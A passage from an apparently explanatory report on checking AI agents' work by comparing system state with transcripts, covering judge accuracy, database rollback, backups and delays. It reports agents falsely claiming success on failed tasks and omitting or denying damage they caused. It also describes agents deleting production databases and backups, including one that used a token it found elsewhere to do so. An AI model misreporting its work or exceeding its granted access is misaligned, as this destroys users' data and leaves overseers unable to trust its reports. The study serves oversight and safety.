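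The judge, GPT-4.1, was too lenient. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two experts label a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, and the experts labeled 72% unsafe, compared with 36% for the judge. The judge often missed cases in which the agent carried out a harmful request without first agreeing to it in words. It also treated tool errors as proof that a task had failed when the agent had got past them.

A scripted check and a model judge differ in both method and evidence, so their disagreements could come from either or both. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) varied only the evidence. Two judges used the same model and the same definitions of harm, but one received the transcript and the other received read-only tools for inspecting what the agent had left behind. The table counts the harmful runs on which both judges gave a verdict.

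| Environment | Harmful runs | Both caught it | Only the state judge | Only the transcript judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command shell | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Desktop | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The transcript judge did worst in the browser, where recorded clicks reveal less about their effects than typed commands do. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, but the transcript showed only that it had saved a card. Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught came from desktop runs in which the agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the computer unchanged. People labelled the desktop runs by reading transcripts, which may favour the transcript judge on those runs.

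When either judge's report of harm triggered an alarm, the judges together caught 86% of the 127 cases, compared with 60% for the transcript judge alone. They also raised false alarms on 15 of 86 harmless desktop runs, compared with 6 for the transcript judge alone.

On the desktop tasks, a single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of the harms, while the two separate judges together caught 77%. With the transcript available, the single judge did less checking of its own, making about half as many tool calls as the judge that had only the state. *Agent World Model* (2026), an earlier study, found the combination better than either source alone, though for training agents to complete tasks. In that study, software computed the differences in the database and gave them to the judge, so the judge could not skip that step. This may explain the different results, and it suggests that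 a company should compute the comparison automatically instead of leaving the judge to decide whether to look.

### How often agents misreport the result

An agent's closing message often claims success when the task has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. Overall, they made 616 false claims, in about 6% of all runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. Only one set of tasks allowed this check, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the lower rate.

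Advani then asked five models to distinguish false claims of success from true ones. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even though some received the full task specification, because they treated confident language as evidence of completion. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of agents' wording reached about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best model found 13%. The classifier had learned how false claims tend to sound in these tests, so it could fail on an agent with a different style.

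*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of false claims in a desktop agent that completed 290 of 361 tasks. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success and none by admitting failure. In one failed run, it wrote in its reasoning that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported the task as done. The agent's claims of success were still correct 81% of the time, which may be often enough for users to stop checking them.

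Agents can also fail to report damage they caused. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models on tasks with hidden hazards and compared each database before and after. The agent caused damage in 739 runs of the main experiment. In 123 of these it left no report, nearly always because it had run out of turns. Of the 616 written reports, at least 26, or 4%, missed or denied the change. The count is a minimum because an automatic check passed any report that named a changed object, and Kaya and colleagues reread only the reports that the check had flagged.

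The environment can also mislead the agent. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. Anyone reading the transcript of such a run would see the same false confirmation. Opening the order would have shown whether the return had gone through.

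### What a comparison can miss

Somebody has to decide which changes are allowed, and reasonable people can disagree. In one task, Kaya and colleagues told the agent to remove everything from the production database except five named tables. A backup copy of the orders was not among the five, so many agents deleted it. Kaya and colleagues counted this as damage because a company would want its backup, but the agents had followed the instruction literally. Of the 392 runs that permanently lost protected data under the databases' default permissions, 215 lost only this backup copy.

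Their scoring could also be too lenient. It checked whether specially marked rows, one in every fifty, had been lost. In 19 of 612 runs of a task about a failing revenue report, the agent deleted production orders without touching a marked row, so the main measure recorded no loss.

Even an exact match with the correct database does not prove that the agent behaved properly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return a product without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leads to the same final state. An agent can also read another customer's file when it shouldn't and leave every record unchanged.

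The comparison software can have faults of its own. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that its test's query tool returned only 100 rows by default, without warning, so the comparison could have missed changes in later rows. The test also needed a label for agents that made an unauthorised change and then declared a refusal, since their final message alone would look reassuring.

On a live system, many differences between snapshots have nothing to do with the agent. Other customers may be changing their addresses while the agent handles the kettle refund. The company can identify the agent's changes by giving it a separate database account and logging which account makes each change. Such a log would also record changes that the agent made and then undid. If an agent makes a folder public for ten minutes and then private again, snapshots from before and after are identical, even if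 a stranger has copied the files. Kernel-level records could also help here, if they cover the machine that holds the folder.

Some harms occur only after the state has been checked. In one of Setia and colleagues' tests, the agent had set up a program to record keystrokes, but the program had not yet produced its effect when the state judge checked. In another, the judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, because it had no copy of the state from before the run. A comparison should include settings as well as data. One of Kaya and colleagues' agents cut an audit log's retention period from seven days to four. No entry had disappeared yet, but the changed setting was already visible. The altered image in OpenAI's package store would also have been visible to anyone who compared it with the original.

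A company can compare only the systems it can read. It can confirm that an agent sent a message, but it cannot inspect the recipient's inbox. For example, Anthropic could not have learned from its own systems that the Philadelphia police had marked Claude's false tip as spam.

### Making mistakes reversible

A comparison can prevent harm if it runs before a change becomes permanent. In the refund example, the shop could let the agent work on a copy of the relevant records. The shop would then compare the copy with the live records and apply only the two required changes and the new timestamp. The wrong address would never reach the live database. If somebody else changed the same order in the meantime, the shop would have to repeat the comparison before applying anything.

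Replit applies the same idea by separating its development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a development database where users can preview changes without risking live data. According to Replit's current documentation, however, publishing the application applies structural changes, including deleted columns, to the production database, so a user who publishes without checking the changes could still lose a column of customer data.

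Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which a program can inspect and then cancel. Kaya and colleagues tested this with a script that deleted a table inside a transaction and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they make such deletions permanent immediately. A company that relies on this method has to test it on its own database.

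Backups protect against mistakes that nobody foresaw. Kaya and colleagues applied 80 scripted mistakes across four databases without any backup, and 68 caused permanent loss. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did. The test conditions were easy because each mistake came right after the backup, with no legitimate work in between. If the company in the customer deletion restored its whole database to the previous month, it would erase a month of new orders, so it would need to copy back only the deleted customers and their related records. Restoring data also does not necessarily restore permissions. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes still existed after the recovery.

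The backup has to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted the production database together with its automatic snapshots. DataTalks.Club got the data back a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. In April, an agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

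A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. ClickHouse, another database in the study, keeps a deleted table for 480 seconds by default. That was long enough in the experiment, where recovery began seconds after the mistake, but it would not have helped the telephone customers, who called a month later. To protect them, the company would have to keep deleted records for longer than customers usually go between orders. That could be many months, and the company might have promised to erase personal data sooner.

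Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a whole table, and restoring those snapshots reversed all 62 losses that agents caused under its default permissions. It takes no snapshot before a change to individual rows, so the overwritten address would need another form of protection.

| Action | What a company can do beforehand | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite records | Keep the old version for a set period | Restore it from a protected copy |
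| Pay someone | Hold the payment for approval | Ask for the money back, perhaps without success |
| Send an e-mail | Hold it in an outbox | Send a correction |
| Disclose a password | Keep it from the agent | Replace it and check who used it |
| Disclose merger plans or a medical record | Keep them from the agent | Limit further spread |

A correction cannot erase an e-mail from the recipient's memory or reverse a decision they made because of it. Holding messages in an outbox for ten minutes would give a reviewer a chance to stop a bad one, but it would slow any agent that needs a reply. Unlike a leaked password, which a company can replace within minutes, a patient's leaked medical history cannot be replaced, so the company has to decide before the agent starts whether the task requires access to it.
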